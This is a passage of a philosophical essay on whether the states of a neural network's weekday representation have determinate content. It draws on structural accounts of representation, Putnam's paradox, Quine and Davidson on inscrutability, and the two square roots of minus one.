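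The user of the fast device misses every appointment by turning up a day early. Suppose a state's content is only its orbit and its relations to the other states. The orbit of any state is the whole week, so state 1 by itself represents only that today is some day of the week, which is true. Its relations to the other states are also correct, since the ring advances one place a day and gives the right number of days between any two states. On this theory the ring misrepresents nothing, so the critics conclude that the theory cannot identify the error that would explain the missed appointments.

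The misprinting device and the fast device are the same machine with different numbers on the states, which complicates the argument. If we rename the misprinting device's state 0 "state 1" and renumber the rest to match, we get the fast device. The doubly shifted device is likewise the ordinary one renumbered. So a wrong state and a wrong output layer can be different faults only if something besides the present ring, its input and its output makes them different.

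Shea can appeal to the device's history. Suppose that it learned from feedback, and that for months state 0 occurred on Mondays, led to "Monday" and got the user to appointments on time. If someone then replaces the output layer with one that prints the next day, the state keeps its old content and the output layer is at fault. If the ring instead jumps two places one night, the output layer is unchanged and the state is at fault. Content would then distinguish two faults that we could not tell apart by intervening on the present machine, as was the case with the network whose answers came a day late.

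Whether a system is in error can also depend on its history. Shea imagines two macaques that lightning has assembled by chance in a swamp. One reaches accurately for grapes, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. At first, neither is getting anything right or wrong. Once grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and reinforced its way of reaching, its reaching can be right or wrong. The second monkey's reaching has gained it no grapes, so it lacks the history that would set such a standard, and Shea does not conclude that it misrepresents where the grapes are.

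A device that had printed "Tuesday" on Mondays from the start, with no designer and no record of success, would be in the second monkey's position. On Shea's account, the fast device is therefore in error only if someone designed it to give the right day or if giving the right day once helped to make it what it is. Trained networks usually meet this condition, since people train them to give right answers. But the condition concerns a network's history, so a researcher can't tell from the activations whether the network meets it.

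### The argument from success

Critics can also start from the device that works. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, call structural similarity a "fuel of success" and argue that it is causally relevant to what a system achieves. Yet the rings of all four devices match the week equally well, and only two of the devices get the user to the dentist on Thursday. The match helps explain why the user arrives on the right day only when combined with a further fact, that a certain state occurs on Thursday and makes the user do what is planned for Thursday. Critics say this is what it means for the state to stand for Thursday.

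The philosopher Robert Cummins's example of a driverless car, which Shea discusses, shows what is missing. As the car moves, its wheels pull a card past a pin, and a slot in the card pushes the pin left or right, which steers the car. The slot has the same bends as the track. But the car cannot detect where it is, so it will hit the walls unless the pin starts at the point in the slot that matches the car's starting point on the track. The match between slot and track explains the car's success only together with this initial correlation and with wheels that keep the card's movement matched to the car's.

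How precisely the starting point must be fixed depends on the track. Suppose the track is a square circuit with four identical sides, and the card forms a loop. The pin can then start at any of four points, and the car will get round equally well. We can explain this success without saying which corner of the card stands for which corner of the track. But if the car also has to stop at a garage on one of the sides, the explanation must include this correspondence.

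So the argument from success shows only that content must be as definite as the outcome it is supposed to explain, which is how Shea states his requirement. It does not show that every explanation needs fully definite content.

### Why similar geometry does not fix content

A related dispute concerns comparisons between whole models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which large models develop similar internal representations because they increasingly approximate a single underlying reality. Their evidence comes from kernel alignment, in which researchers measure how similar a model's activations are for each pair of inputs, do the same for a second model, and compare the two tables of similarities. Huh and colleagues found that the tables agree more as models become larger and more capable, even when the models handle different kinds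 of data.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that this evidence does not determine what the models represent. They start from Jerry Fodor's philosophical problem about correlation. A brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "dog or horse in poor light", and the person would never be mistaken about the horse. Landau and Keren argue that similar geometry does not solve this problem. Two models can have the same pattern of similarities, but the pattern does not explain why a state has one content rather than another, and it provides no criterion for telling correct representation from error.

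The weekday devices are a simple example. If the seven states are equally spaced around a circle, the similarity between two of them depends only on how many days apart they are. The table of similarities for the seven days is therefore the same whether Monday goes with state 0 or state 1. Kernel alignment would give the ordinary device and the fast device a perfect score, although the ordinary device is always right and the fast one is always wrong.

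Landau and Keren also discuss a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that the chance of spurious correlation grows with model size. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported alignment effects disappeared, though some more local ones remained. Spurious correlation is a separate problem from symmetry. The match between a weekday ring and the week is not a coincidence and would remain after the correction, but we still couldn't tell from it which state is Monday.

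Landau and Keren think that supporting a stronger claim would require researchers to identify the states that carry content, explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task, and show what later parts of the model do with them. They doubt that it makes sense to assess content without a particular task in mind. Their criticism applies to conclusions drawn from geometry alone. They accept "representation" as an engineering term and expect mechanistic studies of individual models to help researchers learn what the states represent.

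### Errors as mismatches between interfaces

Someone who finds the freedom harmless can describe all three variants without assigning days to the states. Let i map each actual day to the state that occurs on it, and let o map each state to the day the output layer prints. A device is right if o(i(d)) = d for every day d. In the doubly shifted device, i is one place ahead and o compensates. In the misprinting device, i is normal and o is one day ahead. In the fast device, i is one place ahead and o is normal. For both faulty devices, o(i(d)) = d + 1, which predicts the missed appointments. On this description, the error is a mismatch between interfaces, and no state has to be wrong.

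This reply works for prediction and repair, but it requires more than structure. The equation compares the actual day with the day the printed word names, so "Tuesday" must already mean Tuesday. If the content of the words were also fixed only up to a shift, we could interpret the fast device as printing correct answers in an unusual notation, and there would be no error.

The reply also needs a standard of success, because printing today's name and printing tomorrow's name are equally regular behaviors and only one of them is a failure. That standard has to come from outside the ring, and it may be set by what the user wants, what the designer intended or what Shea calls a task function.

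Shea considers a general version of the reply, which explains behaviour directly by correlation, correspondence and function, without mentioning representation. He argues that if its supporters ignore that these tend to occur together, their explanations will be more complicated and will miss useful generalisations. If they recognise the combination but refuse to call it representation, they have accepted everything he needs and disagree with him only about the label.

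His charge of complexity has some force when there are many interfaces. Suppose a device can get the day from a newspaper, a radio signal or its user, and that it prints the day, gives reminders about the bins and unlocks a shop. One Monday it does everything it should do on Tuesday. Saying that its state represented Tuesday covers all nine combinations of input and output. Shea calls this bridging. An explanation by content groups together many inputs and movements that a step-by-step causal account would treat separately. However, a defender of the interface description can say just as briefly that the ring was one place ahead of the position required for all the outputs. The simplicity comes from the single shared state in the middle, which both sides accept.

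### Structure or the explanation

The argument succeeds against the view that shared structure is the only source of content. All seven readings of a directed ring preserve its structure, but they differ on whether the fast device's state is true on a Monday. Few of the philosophers discussed here, however, rely on structure alone. Shea adds correlation and history, and Facchin notes that some who accept the map-like account of representation combine it with a separate theory of content.

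The complaint has less force against mechanistic explanation. Content up to symmetry is enough to explain how the device gets from one state to the next, or why replacing a state changes the printed word, because these explanations don't involve success or failure. But an explanation of why the user missed the dentist must include the fact that the ring was a day ahead of the week. Shea and Egan disagree about whether that fact is about content. Egan would leave the days to an informal gloss. Shea replies that the setting a system operates in is as much a property of the system as its internal make-up, so it can help determine what the states represent.

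History is harder to fit into a mechanistic explanation than an interface is. Researchers can examine an embedding table or an output layer, but only the past distinguishes the misprinting device from the fast one. Shea himself separates how a system produces an outcome from why it has parts suited to producing it. Its present parts explain the first, and its past explains the second. By that division, a description of the ring and both interfaces fully explains how the faulty device works, even if it doesn't show whether the fault is in the state or the output layer.

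## The view that contact with the world removes the freedom

The view that contact with the world removes the freedom generalizes Shea's combination of structure and correlation. The structure of the ring determines how the contents of its states relate to each other, for example that one state stands for the day three days after the day another state stands for. An interface ties one or more states to particular days, and the structure then fixes the contents of the rest.

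A map on the wall of a shopping centre works in the same way. The drawing shows how the shops lie relative to each other, and a red dot labelled "you are here" ties a point on the drawing to a place in the building. Ismael's *The Situated Self* explains that the dot refers to a place partly by being there, so it doesn't need to describe the place. Someone can also have the drawing without the dot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* discusses the philosopher John Perry's example of Rudolf Lingens, who is lost in the Stanford library and may know what the world is like without knowing where he is on the map. Similarly, a weekday ring without an interface shows how the days relate to each other but not which point stands for which day.

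### Selecting a target

Johnson (2002), in *Structural Semantics*, calls the general difficulty the uniqueness problem. If a mental state represents whatever shares its structure, it represents more than one thing, because several external systems share that structure.

In *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, Bartels (2006) responds that a structural relation determines only what a representation could represent, and that a "representational mechanism" determines what it actually represents. The structural relation is a homomorphism, which carries the relations of one structure over to another but may merge several items into one. The mechanism can be intentional, which means that it depends on somebody's purposes, or it can be a causal relation that holds whatever anybody intends.

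Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, illustrate the proposal with a model and four possible targets, of which only A1 and A2 have the right structure. The model represents A1 correctly if the mechanism selects A1, and misrepresents A3 if the mechanism selects A3 instead. It does not represent A4, which lacks the right structure and has not been selected. Bartels can therefore distinguish misrepresenting something from not representing it, which is difficult for a theory that uses structure alone.

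A mechanism of this kind could determine that the ring of seven states represents the days of the week rather than the letter names of the musical notes. But this would not determine which state stands for Monday, because all seven readings map the states to the days of the week. To settle that, the mechanism also has to connect particular states with particular days.

Pero and Suárez object that the mechanism alone determines the target in Bartels's theory, since it can select a target whether or not the structures match. They add that if the mechanism selects A1 and somebody mistakes A2 for the target, no structural fact reveals the mistake. Their second point holds for the ring too, where nothing in the structure reveals that someone has called Monday's state "Tuesday". But the ring's structure helps determine which day each state represents. Given that structure, the mechanism may need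 to connect only one state to its day, instead of connecting them all one by one.

### Pointing in a duplicated universe

P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) argues that description alone cannot guarantee that we have picked out a single individual. The course handout *Transcendental response* (2022) illustrates the argument with Gustav Mahler. Suppose someone identifies Mahler only by description, as the husband of Alma Mahler, the composer of the Sixth Symphony, and so on. However long the list, another region of the universe might contain a person who fits all of it. Strawson calls this possibility massive reduplication. Pointing removes the ambiguity, because only one of the two people can be in the place pointed to. A speaker who can't point at Mahler can still point at something connected with him, for example by calling him the composer of the music now playing.

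A universe made of two matching halves is a symmetric domain, because swapping everything in one half with its double in the other preserves all the relations. If neither half has symmetries of its own, this swap is the only automorphism apart from the identity, and pointing at one object is enough to rule it out. Everything else then has a definite place relative to that object. Strawson ultimately answers that all individuals have unique locations in a single framework of space and time. He presents this as something we have to assume to think about particular things, and does not deduce it from anything more basic.

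The handout also raises a doubt about pointing. Suppose an orchestra plays the Sixth Symphony so badly that it sounds exactly like a piece by another composer. A speaker who points at the performance still seems to mean the Sixth Symphony, which suggests that pointing works only together with some description of its target. Similarly, an interface's response on a certain morning does not by itself show whether the state stands for the weekday, the date or the weather. Anchoring a state to Monday presupposes that the states stand for days of the week.

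### How many anchors a domain needs

Let f and g be two readings that preserve the structure and agree about every anchored state. Then g is f followed by some automorphism s, and s leaves every anchored day in place because f and g agree about the anchored states. Conversely, following f with any automorphism that leaves those days in place gives another acceptable reading. So the number of remaining readings equals the number of automorphisms that leave every anchored day in place.

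Mathematicians call a set of items a base of a permutation group if the identity is the only member of the group that fixes every item in the set. The anchors leave exactly one reading when the anchored days form a base. How many anchors this takes depends on which relations count:

| Relations that count | Week | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Which item follows which | Any one day | Any one month |
| Which items are neighbours, in either direction | Any two days | Any two months that are not six months apart |
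| Only whether two differences are equal | Any two days | Any two months that are one or five months apart |

If the domain's structure includes which day follows which, its automorphisms are shifts. A shift that leaves one day in place leaves them all in place, so anchoring one day is enough to fix the rest.

If only neighbours count, anchoring one state to Monday still allows a reflection that exchanges Tuesday with Sunday, Wednesday with Saturday, and Thursday with Friday. This reflection moves every day except Monday, so a second anchor on any other day rules it out. With twelve months, an even number, a reflection can leave two opposite months in place. Anchors on January and July still allow one that exchanges February with December, March with November, April with October, May with September, and June with August. Anchors on January and February would rule out every reflection, and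 so would anchors on January, July, and any third month.

If only equal differences count, an automorphism has the form s(x) = ux + v modulo 7. Suppose it fixes two different days a and b. Subtracting ub + v = b from ua + v = a gives u(a − b) = a − b, so (u − 1)(a − b) is a multiple of 7. Since 7 is prime and a − b is not a multiple of 7, u must be 1, and then v must be 0. Anchoring any two days therefore determines the reading of all seven, even though this structure allows 42 readings without anchors.

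For the months of the year, the same product has to be a multiple of 12, which is easier to achieve. If the anchors are January and March, which are two months apart, the multiplier 7 also leaves both in place, because (7 − 1) × 2 = 12. It keeps every second month after them in place too, but swaps February with August, April with October, and June with December. January and July are worse anchors, since all four multipliers leave both in place, so four readings remain. Neighbouring months are therefore a better choice for anchoring such a ring.

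An anchor can also be redundant. In addition modulo 7, an anchor on 0 adds nothing because every automorphism already fixes 0, while an anchor on any other number determines the rest.

These counts are a reply to the charge that the mechanism alone fixes the reading. Seven states with no relations among them have 5,040 readings, and it takes six anchors to reduce them to one. A directed ring of seven states needs only one anchor, because its structure makes the other five unnecessary.

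### The interface must break the symmetry

Causal contact with the days of the week is not enough to fix which state stands for which day. An alarm that goes off at seven every morning is in contact with all seven days, but it does the same thing on each of them, so connecting it to the ring of states cannot show which state stands for Monday.

Van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, illustrates the general point with a sphere. We can assign coordinates to the points of a perfectly symmetric geometric sphere in many ways, but we cannot single out one point as the North Pole, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. We can do this for the Earth because we have independent ways of identifying a place on it. We could also do it for a geometric sphere that already stands in a suitable relation to some other object.

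Let c(d) be the signal that the interface gives on day d, and suppose that the reading f fits the signals, so that each state x occurs together with the signal c(f(x)). For an automorphism s, the reading "s after f" predicts the signal c(s(f(x))). It fits equally well if c(s(d)) = c(d) for every day d, so the interface eliminates only those automorphisms that would change the signal on at least one day. The alarm gives the same signal on all seven days, so it eliminates no automorphisms. An anchor is the special case of a signal that occurs on only one day.

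Some interfaces lie between these extremes. A buzzer that sounds on Saturday and Sunday never singles out one day, but it is enough to fix every day in a directed week, though not in an undirected one. So an interface does not need a different signal for every day, and whether it succeeds depends on the structure it works with.

The surroundings must also differ in a way that distinguishes the items being represented. The sun rises on Mondays and Tuesdays alike, so a light sensor cannot anchor a ring of weekdays, however sensitive it is. It can help with a ring of months, since days are longer in June than in December. Suppose the year is exactly symmetric about June and December, so that January days are as long as November days, February days as long as October days, and so on. Day length then fixes every month in a directed year, but in an undirected year it still allows the reflection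 that swaps months with equal day length. Similarly, an animal in a square room with four identical walls cannot use the walls to tell which direction is which. An embedding table does better with weekdays because it has a separate entry for each name, but this ties states to words and not yet to days.

### The objection that a causal link is only more theory

An opponent can ask how the interface fixes content. The best-known version of this challenge is Hilary Putnam's argument about reference. In *Models and Reality* (1980), he considers an interpretation on which "cat" refers to dogs and "dog" refers to cats. If we adjust the interpretation of all the other words to compensate, everything we believe can still come out true. The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not dogs, cause us to use the word. Putnam answers that a causal theory of reference is more theory,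 and we can reinterpret its word "causes" along with the rest unless "metaphysical glue" already attaches that word to one definite relation. He thinks pointing doesn't solve the problem either, since what a gesture refers to is at least as problematic as what a word refers to.

His argument also applies to the week. Suppose that Mondays cause state 0, and that we use the sentence "Mondays cause state 0" as our anchor. Now let "Monday" refer to Tuesdays, and shift the other names in the same way. Let "causes" refer to the relation that a day has to a state when the day before it causes that state. The sentence is still true, because the day before Tuesday causes state 0, so it gives us no reason to prefer the original reading to the shifted one. Another sentence about causes would not help, because we could reinterpret that one too.

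Lewis (1984), in an article also called *Putnam's Paradox*, replies that this is a mistake about what a constraint on reference is. If the constraint is causal, an interpretation must assign to "cat" the things that actually stand in the causal relation to our use of the word, not just make our theory of that relation come out true. In the case of the week, Mondays cause state 0 and Tuesdays do not, regardless of whether anyone writes that sentence or how we interpret it.

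Lewis admits that this reply will not win the debate. Whatever constraint someone proposes, a challenger can ask how the words of the proposal got their reference, and can ask again after each answer. Lewis follows the philosopher Michael Devitt in holding that the proposal may still be correct, and that its words may refer because of the constraint they describe. Putnam's challenge would succeed if we gave our words their reference purely by stipulation, since the stipulation would be one more thing we say or think. Lewis concludes that reference is not entirely up to us.

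He also explains how structure and anchors can together fix reference. A detective might introduce two names at once, Jack the Ripper and Jill the Slasher, by saying what each of them did and how they are related. Both names can acquire bearers together, as long as the detective's other words already refer. But if every word had to acquire its reference this way, none would already refer, and almost any sufficiently large world would make the whole theory true. The two names correspond to the unanchored states of a ring, and the words that already refer correspond to its anchors.

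Lewis himself relies on eligibility, rather than causation, to defeat Putnam. In his view, some things and classes are more eligible to be referred to than others because they reflect real similarities in nature. For example, the class of silver things is more eligible than a random collection of objects. Eligibility can't determine which state is Monday, because a shift exchanges days that are equally natural. But it does count against reinterpreting "causes", since causing something is a more natural relation than coming the day after something that causes it. Anyone who uses Lewis to defend anchors therefore needs causation to fix the day, and may want eligibility to keep "causes" from being reinterpreted.

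Van Fraassen rejects the appeal to eligibility and thinks the paradox arises only from a confusion about our own language. To specify an interpretation that assigns things in the world to our words, we must be able to describe those things. We can then also say that an interpretation is wrong when it assigns dogs to "cat". This answer does not extend to anthropologists who have only recordings of an unknown language, because they do not yet understand the words they are studying.

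A researcher who sees only the activations of a weekday ring is in the anthropologists' position with regard to its states. But the researcher already understands the word "Monday" and can find out that Mondays, or uses of the word, produce state 0. If Putnam's argument showed that this discovery fixes nothing, it would show the same about a discovery concerning cats, or about any word in a scientific report, so it would give no special reason to doubt the anchors of a ring. Putnam does not draw this sceptical conclusion. He holds that the use of a language already fixes its interpretation, and he accepts that causal accounts of how the brain takes in information may be good science.

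Lewis's reply leaves a more specific challenge unanswered. Many things cause a state, and a causal theory must specify which of them the state represents. Putnam notes that the main cause of our beliefs about electrons may well be textbooks, although the beliefs are about electrons. The causes of a calendar's state on Monday likewise include the clock inside it, the person who set it and its state on Sunday. Mondays do cause state 0, but this settles the content only if it is the right kind of causal connection.

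### Anchors at the input and at the output

An interface can anchor a state through its causes or its effects. State 0 has an input anchor if it occurs on Mondays, and an output anchor if it makes the device print "Monday" or open the shop at Monday's opening hour. Either kind can satisfy the symmetry condition, and a system may need both. In an undirected ring, for example, an input could tie state 0 to Monday while an output ties state 2 to Wednesday. The two anchors together determine the reading, though neither is enough alone.

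Extra anchors also help detect mistakes. Suppose that the output for state 2 is "Thursday". States 0 and 2 are two places apart on the ring, but Monday and Thursday are three days apart, so no reading fits both anchors and something must be wrong. If the output is "Saturday", however, the days are two apart in the other direction, so the reversed reading fits both anchors and the mistake goes unnoticed without a further anchor.

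When the input and the output each have enough anchors to determine a reading, the two readings can differ. If both preserve the structure, they differ by an automorphism. In the device that prints "Tuesday" on Mondays, this automorphism is a shift by one day, so state 0 might stand for Monday on the input reading and Tuesday on the output reading. This does not restore the original freedom, because state 0 has two candidates instead of seven and both readings give the states the same order and spacing.

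One can assign content to the state by its input, by its output or, like Shea, by the device's history. One can also accept both contents, so that the state reports Monday and directs the user to do what is planned for Tuesday. The device then contains a mismatch, but neither content is more truly what the state represents than the other.

The ring's structure can help locate the fault in some disagreements between the input and output readings. Suppose that the input anchors are normal and that the output layer swaps only the names "Monday" and "Tuesday". The input reading then preserves the order of the days and the output reading doesn't, which is a reason to locate the fault in the output layer. If the output layer instead shifts every name by one day, both readings fit the ring perfectly. The structure gives no reason to prefer either of two interfaces that differ by one of its symmetries.

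## The view that the content was never determinate

When a device's input supports one reading of its states and its output supports a shifted one, we can keep looking for a further fact that decides between them. Some philosophers would instead conclude that there is no such fact, because a state's position on the ring is all the content it has.

### The argument from dependence

The argument has three premises:

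1. What a state represents depends entirely on the system's make-up, history and use, including its connections to things outside it.
2. Some automorphism of the target domain, other than the identity, leaves all of these facts unchanged.
3. If the facts support two readings equally, neither is the one right reading.

An automorphism s leaves the facts unchanged if a full description of how the system relates to the items in the domain stays true when we replace each item d with s(d). If s does this and f is the right reading, then whatever makes f right also makes "s after f" right. These are different readings, because s moves at least one item, so there is no single right reading. If state 0 stands for Monday, it stands equally well for the day that s puts in Monday's place.

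On this view, a state's whole content is its orbit and its relations to the other states. The orbit is determined only by the automorphisms that leave the facts unchanged. For example, suppose the states for the seven days form an undirected ring, and its only tie to particular days is a buzzer that sounds at weekends. The state for Wednesday then has definite content, while the other six each have two candidate days.

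A calendar does not satisfy premise 2, because Mondays cause its state 0 and Tuesdays do not. A seven-day timer comes much closer. Its user can press a button on any day to put the ring in state 0. The ring advances every midnight, and a bell sounds when it returns to state 0. If presses have fallen equally often on every day of the week, state 0 has occurred no more often on Mondays than on Tuesdays, and the bell does the same job on either day. It would be strange to insist that state 0 stands for Monday. Someone could say that it stands for Monday during a week that began with a Monday press, but this content would change with the day of the press and make no difference to when the bell sounds.

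### Quine and Davidson on reference

W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson reached a much broader conclusion about words. In *Ontological Relativity* (1968), Quine imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might refer to rabbits, but anyone who points at a rabbit also points at an undetached part of a rabbit and at a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that helps only if the linguist has already translated "the same", and a different translation of that phrase can compensate for a different translation of "gavagai".

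Quine generalized the point with proxy functions, which map every object one-to-one to another object. One of his later examples maps each physical thing to its "cosmic complement", the rest of the universe. If "Fido" refers to everything except Fido, and "is a dog" applies to the complements of dogs, then "Fido is a dog" is still true in exactly the same circumstances. Quine held that evidence about reference comes only through whole sentences, so no evidence could favour the ordinary scheme, and that there is no further fact about which scheme is correct. As Nimtz notes, Quine later wrote that "indeterminacy" would have been a better word than "inscrutability", since the thesis does not concern the limits of our knowledge.

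Davidson argued for a similar conclusion in *The Inscrutability of Reference* (1979). He thought a theory of a language should say what each name refers to and when each predicate applies, and that we should be able to derive from this when any sentence is true. An interpreter tests the theory by comparing these results with the circumstances in which speakers accept each sentence. In *Davidson on reference* (2012), Robert Williams shows how a strange theory can pass this test. Suppose "Asa" refers to Asa's best friend, Beth, and "runs" applies to anyone who is the best friend of someone who runs. If no two people share a best friend, "Asa runs" is still true exactly when Asa runs.

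The general recipe uses any one-to-one mapping p of the universe onto itself:

1. If the ordinary theory says that a name refers to n, the new theory says that it refers to p(n).
2. If the ordinary theory says that a predicate applies to the things that are F, the new theory says that it applies to y when y = p(x) for some x that is F.
3. The new theory therefore counts the sentence as true when p(n) = p(x) for some x that is F. Since p is one-to-one, x must be n, so the sentence is true exactly when n is F.

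Because p can send Asa anywhere, Davidson concluded that there is no fact about what "Asa" refers to. He thought, for example, that we have no grounds for assigning the name "Londres" to London instead of Sydney.

Robert Williams (2008), in *Permutations and foster problems*, doubts that the recipe works within Davidson's own kind of theory. The principle the recipe needs also revives the philosopher John Foster's older problem that a theory can get the truth of sentences right without giving their meanings. If Davidson must exclude such theories, he may also have to exclude some of the strange reference schemes.

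Johnson treats Quine's arguments about translation as a version of the uniqueness problem for theories that base mental content on structure. But a ring of weekdays allows fewer reinterpretations than Quine's or Davidson's arguments do. Their arguments can use an arbitrary mapping p because the predicates are reinterpreted to compensate. If the ordinary relation is S, the compensating relation holds between y and z when S holds between p⁻¹(y) and p⁻¹(z). When p is an automorphism, the compensating relation is S itself. Shifting the week is an automorphism, so "follows" keeps its ordinary meaning. But if "Asa" is reinterpreted to refer to Beth, "runs" needs a new meaning. Someone who insists that predicates keep their ordinary meanings can therefore reject Davidson's argument and still face the question of which state represents Monday.

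### The square roots of minus one

Mathematics has a case of indeterminacy that requires no compensating changes in interpretation and that no causal or historical facts can resolve. The complex numbers have the form a + bi, where a and b are real numbers and i² = −1. The number −i is also a square root of −1. Complex conjugation sends a + bi to a − bi, so it exchanges i and −i and leaves every real number in place.

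Complex conjugation preserves both addition and multiplication. The product of a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. The product of their conjugates, a − bi and c − di, is (ac − bd) − (ad + bc)i, which is the conjugate of the first product. Conjugation is therefore an automorphism, and i and −i share an orbit. The numbers 1 and −1 do not, because 1 is its own square and −1 is not.

Gottlob Frege wrote in 1884 that a geometrical point, considered on its own, cannot be told apart from any other, but that each number has its own peculiarities. Robert Brandom pointed out that i and −i are a counterexample. Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, retells Brandom's (1996) story about a group of English speakers who lose contact with everyone else before anyone has invented complex numbers. They develop the theory themselves and call the two square roots of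 −1 "/" and "\". Replacing "i" with "−i" throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth value the same, so nothing the group does in mathematics could favour translating "/" as "i" over translating it as "−i". Field thinks there is no uniquely correct translation, not even a hidden one.

The example also raised a problem for structuralism, the view that mathematics is about structures. *What Structural Objects Could Be* (Călinoiu 2020) traces the modern form to Paul Benacerraf, who observed in 1965 that mathematicians can build the whole numbers out of sets in different ways. Ernst Zermelo's 2 is the set {{∅}}, where ∅ is the empty set, and John von Neumann's is {∅, {∅}}. Both constructions satisfy the laws of arithmetic, so Benacerraf concluded that numbers are neither kind of set. Stewart Shapiro answers that numbers are positions in a structure, with no nature beyond their relations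 to the other positions. This gives the numeral "2" a definite referent, because no other whole number has the same position. Field points out that this answer does not help with "i", because the positions of i and −i do not differ structurally.

John Burgess (1999) and Jukka Keränen (2001) turned this into an objection. If a number is nothing more than its relations to other numbers, and i and −i are related to the rest in the same way, it is unclear what makes them two numbers. In *Realistic structuralism's identity crisis*, Button (2006) summarises Keränen's argument as saying that the properties and relations of such a structure cannot show its indiscernible positions to be distinct. James Ladyman replied that some relations can. For example, i and −i add up to 0, but neither adds up to 0 with itself, so they cannot be one number. Button objects that this reply fails for some other structures,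 such as two points with no relations between them, which are distinct even though no such relation distinguishes them.

Shapiro argues in *Identity, indiscernibility, and ante rem structuralism* that mathematical practice takes identity for granted and does not require us to say what makes each object the one it is. On this view, two states of the ring can have the same orbit but different content. Every state's orbit is the whole week, but states 0 and 1 stand for different days on each of the seven readings.

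Shapiro also explains how people can use "i" without singling out a root. In a proof, someone who knows that an equation has a solution may write "let c be a solution" and reason about c, using only what is true of every solution. Logicians call such a letter a parameter. In the later article *An i for an i*, Shapiro develops the suggestion that "i" is such a parameter and says that this may require us to rethink what singular terms do. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *What i and -i could not be* (2018) mentions another option, from Uri Nodelman and Edward Zalta, in which "i" and "−i" do not refer at all and a sentence containing them is shorthand for a general claim about the roots.

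### Standing partly for each candidate

Field accepts that "i" refers, but denies that it refers determinately to one root. He had developed this idea in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), where he argued that a name can partially denote several things and a predicate can partially signify several properties or relations. His example in the later paper is "heavier than" as people used it before Newton. Nobody then distinguished mass from weight, which correlate almost perfectly near the Earth's surface. Field concludes that the expression "sort of stood for" each of two relations, having more mass than and having more weight than.

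If one object has both more mass and more weight than another, it was determinately heavier in the old sense, because "it is heavier" is true whether "heavier" means more mass or more weight. But if an object on Earth has less mass and more weight than one on the Moon, the Earth object is heavier by weight but not by mass, so there is no fact about which was heavier in the old sense.

In the story of the two roots, "/² = −1" is true whichever root we assign to "/", so it is determinately true. "/ = i" is true on one assignment and false on the other. Field adds that the assignments to different terms are connected. The speakers accept that / and \ are different numbers, so neither root can be the referent of both terms at once. For the seven-day timer, the same method gives these results:

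| Statement | Readings on which it is true | Status |
|---|---|---|
| State 3 stands for the day three days after the day of state 0 | 7 of 7 | Determinately true |
| State 0 stands for some day of the week | 7 of 7 | Determinately true |
| States 0 and 1 stand for the same day | 0 of 7 | Determinately false |
| State 0 stands for Monday | 1 of 7 | No fact |

Mathematicians lose nothing if Field is right, because every theorem about complex numbers is true on both assignments. Anyone who wants to avoid the indeterminate term can start sentences with "whenever x is a root of −1 and y is its conjugate". Physicists and electrical engineers often describe the same wave with opposite signs in front of the root, and their predictions agree as long as each group uses its own convention consistently. A problem would arise only if somebody mixed the two notations and needed to know whether / was i,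 which is the kind of question Field calls a "don't care".

### Whether weekdays are like the two roots

Weekdays resemble the roots i and −i only if we ignore most of what we know about the days. Conjugation preserves every arithmetical fact about the roots, but shifting the week preserves which day follows which and not, for example, which days the banks open. Since the symmetry holds only for the order of the days, it supports premise 2 only for a system whose make-up, history and use depend on that order alone.

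Numbers also differ from days in having no effects, so no contact with i could have attached the word to i instead of −i. A calendar does have contact with Mondays, and such contact could fix a state's content even if Mondays and Tuesdays were alike in every other way, just as pointing can pick out one of two perfect doubles. The dependence argument therefore works only if both the domain and the system's contact with it are symmetric. The timer's contact with its domain is symmetric over many presses.

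*Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* compares the roots with AND and OR gates. It reports an argument by Doherty that structuralists about computation risk the absurd conclusion that a computer's digits are indiscernible. The physical states of a weekday ring are discernible, because they are different patterns of activation that an experimenter can tell apart. But which day each pattern represents may be indeterminate.

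The case of the roots shows that indeterminacy can exist without harming the practice that contains it, but not that any actual ring of weekdays is indeterminate. An output layer that prints "Monday" for one state and "Tuesday" for another already treats the states differently, so a defender of the view has to argue either that the words themselves are indeterminate or that printing them has no bearing on what the states represent.

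### Searle's objection and the home language

John Searle argues against Quine in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) that speakers know what they mean. A speaker who says "rabbit" means a rabbit and not an undetached part of one, and knows this without watching their own behaviour. If a theory that considers only outward behaviour implies that these two meanings do not differ, Searle thinks that refutes the theory. He adds that we could not understand Quine's thesis unless we already grasped that difference.

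Searle can make this objection and still accept premise 1 as stated above. He thinks that brains produce minds, so he can include a speaker's mental states in the speaker's make-up. He can then say that these states differ between someone who means rabbits and someone who means rabbit parts, which would make premise 2 false of speakers.

Quine replies that reference makes sense only relative to a background language, as position makes sense only relative to a coordinate system. We could ask what the words of the background language refer to, and then ask the same about the language in which we answer. In practice, he says, we stop by "acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value". In our own language, "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and there is nothing more to say about its reference. According to *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), a claim about what another person's word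 refers to is, for Quine, only a claim about how we can map that person's words onto ours while accommodating all their observable behaviour.

Searle objected that if there is no fact about what I mean in my own language, translating other people's words into it cannot create one. His objection is strong for the word "rabbit", since most people are more confident that they mean rabbits than they are of any theory of meaning. It is much weaker for the square roots of −1. Mathematicians asked which root they mean can only answer "i, and not −i", and people who had always used the symbols the other way round would give the same answer. The objection is weaker still for a state inside a timer, because the argument that the state has a definite content cannot start from someone's knowledge of what they themselves mean.

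### Whether the view undermines our own words

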